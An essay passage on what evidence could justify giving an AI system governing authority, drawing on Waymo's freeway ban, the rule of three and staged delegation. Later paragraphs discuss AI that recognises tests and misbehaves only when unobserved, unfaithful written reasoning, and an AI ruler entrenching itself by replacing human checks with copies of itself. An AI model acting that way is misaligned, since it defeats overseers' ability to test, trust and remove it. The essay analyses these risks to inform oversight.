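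California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No one was hurt and there were no collisions, but the state called the cars an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them earlier that year, after similar incidents in May, but the changes it made then had not solved the problem.

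Waymo's good average and the state's ban are compatible. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and a car that enters a closed road doesn't add to the injury count unless it hits someone. An average can also hide who bears the risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, lists "risk transfer" and negligent driving among the problems that overall failure rates miss. Self-driving cars could injure fewer people in total but more cyclists. Similarly, an AI official could reduce the average wait for a benefit but wrongly refuse more disabled applicants.

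### How long a clean record must be

For the worst kinds of failure, a government would want a record with none at all. Even a clean record leaves some doubt, and the amount depends on its length. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

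*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A hundred cases without a failure still leave a failure rate of 3% plausible, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

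The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, did the same calculation for cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's conclusion that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. A head of government who makes ten major decisions a year would need 300 years to make 3,000. At that pace, even a disaster rate of one in 1,000 would mean one disaster a century.

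An AI system could collect cases much faster, because 300 cities could each run a copy and produce 3,000 decisions in a year. But copies of one model will often make the same mistake in the same circumstances, as the three Waymo cars did at Burlingame. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases a sample is worth:

*effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each group made under the same circumstances, such as all the decisions copies make during one recession. The correlation *r* is 0 if decisions in a group fail independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With 10,000 decisions in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to 10,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 920 independent cases. If none of the 10,000 failed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 300, compared with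 one in 3,300 if the decisions were independent.

Running more copies through the same recessions adds little evidence. With 1,000 decisions in each group, the total rises to 100,000, but they provide only as much evidence as about 990 independent cases. To get much more, the government would have to wait for more recessions. It also wouldn't know the correlation, since it can't tell from a record without failures whether failures tend to occur together.

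### What a certificate would require

A government would have to publish the pass mark before the trial began. Waymo publishes the criteria it uses to decide whether its cars are ready, but Diella's job is still too vague for anyone to say what would count as failure. The government would also need to know about every attempt, because a developer can keep submitting new versions until one passes. If a useless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. The test cases should stay secret, because publishing the pass mark encourages developers to train for the test at the expense of everything else, as Campbell's law predicts.

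The easiest way to build a record is to log the AI's advice before officials decide and compare the two later. This does little harm because people still make the decisions, but it is slow. If the AI agrees with the officials nine times out of ten, only 100 of every 1,000 decisions help compare them. When they disagree, the government follows its officials and never learns how the AI's option would have turned out. To find out, it could toss a coin on minor matters to decide whose advice to follow. Even if it always became clear later who had been right, it would take about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 decisions, to recognise an AI that was right in 60% of them.

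The result also depends on which humans the AI has to beat. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, which is fair for judging whether its cars make the streets safer. A passenger who already has a careful driver might reasonably want a car that is safer than that driver. Similarly, an AI system that did better than a corrupt procurement office might still do worse than an honest one, and a country can try to get an honest office without AI.

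Trials also have to cover rare crises. Suppose an AI system saves a government one million euros on every routine decision but loses two billion in a crisis that comes, on average, once in 1,000 decisions. The government would lose an average of about one billion euros per 1,000 decisions, yet a trial of 500 decisions has a 61% chance of containing no crisis. Testers can stage crises in a simulation or replay old ones, but simulated citizens may react unrealistically, and the model's training data may include how the old crises ended.

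Events with no precedent are even harder to predict. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Alexander cites this as one example of the best forecasters, both human and AI, underestimating AI progress every year. Their good records on elections and share prices didn't make them accurate about a subject that was changing unusually fast.

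A certificate should also apply only to the version that earned it. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software changes constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove most of the miles. Waymo assesses each software release separately for this reason, and *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, limits its findings to the vehicles it examined. For a system like Cassi's, which combines several models with a news search, replacing any part could change the forecasts.

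Running each new version of the AI on all the logged cases is a better compromise than forbidding updates, which would leave a government without improvements and security fixes. If the new version gives the same answer as the old one in 9,900 out of 10,000 cases, experts can concentrate on the 100 that changed. They still won't know whether the two versions would agree in a crisis unlike anything in the log.

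The hardest requirement is that a system behave the same way when it has power as it did during testing. Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test less informative, though it doesn't mean that the models are hiding anything. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a system would abuse real power. Suppose also that an abusive system would have a 90% chance of recognising each test, and would misbehave only in the tests it didn't recognise. If the system passes 20 independent tests, the officials should lower their estimate to about 1.3%. If an abusive system would recognise every test, their estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the system passes.

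Testers can make their tests more realistic or hide them among ordinary work, but they can't give a system an army to find out whether it would misuse one. People, too, may behave differently once they have power. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the throne. Nobody could have predicted this from his work as a shepherd. But human tyrants depend on officials and soldiers who could refuse to obey, whereas an AI ruler could replace those people with copies of itself.

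### What is easier to test in an AI

In other ways an AI system is easier to examine than a minister. Auditors can give it the same case twice with one fact changed. They could test a system like Diella for favouritism by swapping the names on two bids and checking whether the ranking changes. A human official would remember the first version and guess the purpose of the second. Auditors could also run the same case 100 times to measure how much the answer varies by chance, which nobody can do with a president's decision to order a raid.

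Similar methods could test causal forecasts. Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to have AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, so they can observe the counterfactual. The game is much simpler than a country, but if a system can't predict what a decision changes in *Freeciv*, researchers have reason to doubt its advice on taxes.

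A government could also copy a good AI adviser and use it in every ministry, whereas a country can have only one Mario Draghi. But every copy would share the same hidden faults, so a government might prefer to use several different models and treat their disagreements as a warning. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they may not, because developers train many of them on much of the same text.

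Finally, a government can log everything an AI system reads and writes, so an inquiry into its decisions should not lack documents as Admiral Holloway's inquiry did. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. Somebody also has to protect the logs. Albania's government says that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but auditors could not rely on the records if the people who ran the system could edit them.

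### Granting authority in steps

The safest way to use such evidence would be to grant authority gradually and keep the power to revoke it. An AI system might first advise on tenders, then award small contracts subject to a human veto, and then larger ones with a right of appeal. Each step would produce evidence about how the system would handle the next, and a mistake at any step would do less harm than one made with full authority.

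Waymo's permission to drive has worked roughly like this. Its cars carried passengers on city streets for years before they began taking riders in California on freeways, in November 2025 according to Sataua. When the cars mishandled construction closures, the state withdrew the freeway permission before anyone was hurt and left the rest in place. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. But the case also shows that performance at one step can be weak evidence about the next, since hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not prepared the cars for construction closures on freeways.

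Taking authority back was easy because plenty of people still know how to drive on a freeway. A government that dismissed its procurement staff after three good years might have nobody left to take over from the AI. It could guard against this by holding drills where officials run procurement without the AI for a week. The drills would cost money and sometimes produce worse decisions, so ministers would be tempted to cancel them, especially if the AI had been doing well.

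The main objection to this approach is that the last step can't be tested. At every earlier step, people can still overrule the system or switch it off. A system that behaves well only because people could remove it would produce the same record up to that point as one that would behave well anyway. So for the rule of three, an AI that nobody can remove has had zero trials, whatever it did before.

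One answer is to give an AI only limited authority that people can take back. Constitutions treat human rulers this way, with elections, term limits and courts, because nobody can test in advance how a person would behave with unlimited power. This deals with the objection as long as people can actually take the authority back. They could lose this ability without deciding to, as they come to depend on the AI for information, law enforcement and eventually checks on its own performance. A parliament might keep the legal right to dismiss an AI but have no practical way to do it.

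### Would any evidence be enough?

Some opponents would refuse to give an AI system authority to govern even if its record were perfect. Many of them believe that people are entitled to choose and remove those who govern them, as Lee Kuan Yew's critics argued about Singapore. A certificate that only statisticians can check would also probably not meet Estlund's standard for justifying authority.

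Those who would delegate authority to an AI on sufficient evidence reply that refusing also harms people. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 crashes that would have injured someone, and those injuries would have happened if cities had waited for certainty before allowing the cars. If an AI system could run a hospital service with far fewer deaths, patients would have a serious objection to leaving it under human managers. They add that democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates.

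This is a strong argument for delegating particular tasks but a weaker one for letting an AI system rule. Elected politicians set the central bank's aim and can change the law that gives it power. People can also decline to ride in a driverless taxi, though pedestrians can't avoid encountering one, but nobody can opt out of their government. Someone can therefore accept the evidence about driverless cars and consistently refuse to let an AI system choose a country's aims.

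The two sides may agree on more than they seem to. An opponent who worries mainly about evidence could accept an AI that awards small contracts under review, and a supporter who takes the evidence seriously has to admit that no track record covers power that people can't take back. To justify that kind of power, supporters would need to understand how a system makes decisions well enough to predict what it would do in situations it has never faced. They might also propose that citizens approve the transfer in a referendum, although the next generation would have had no vote in it and no way to reverse the result.
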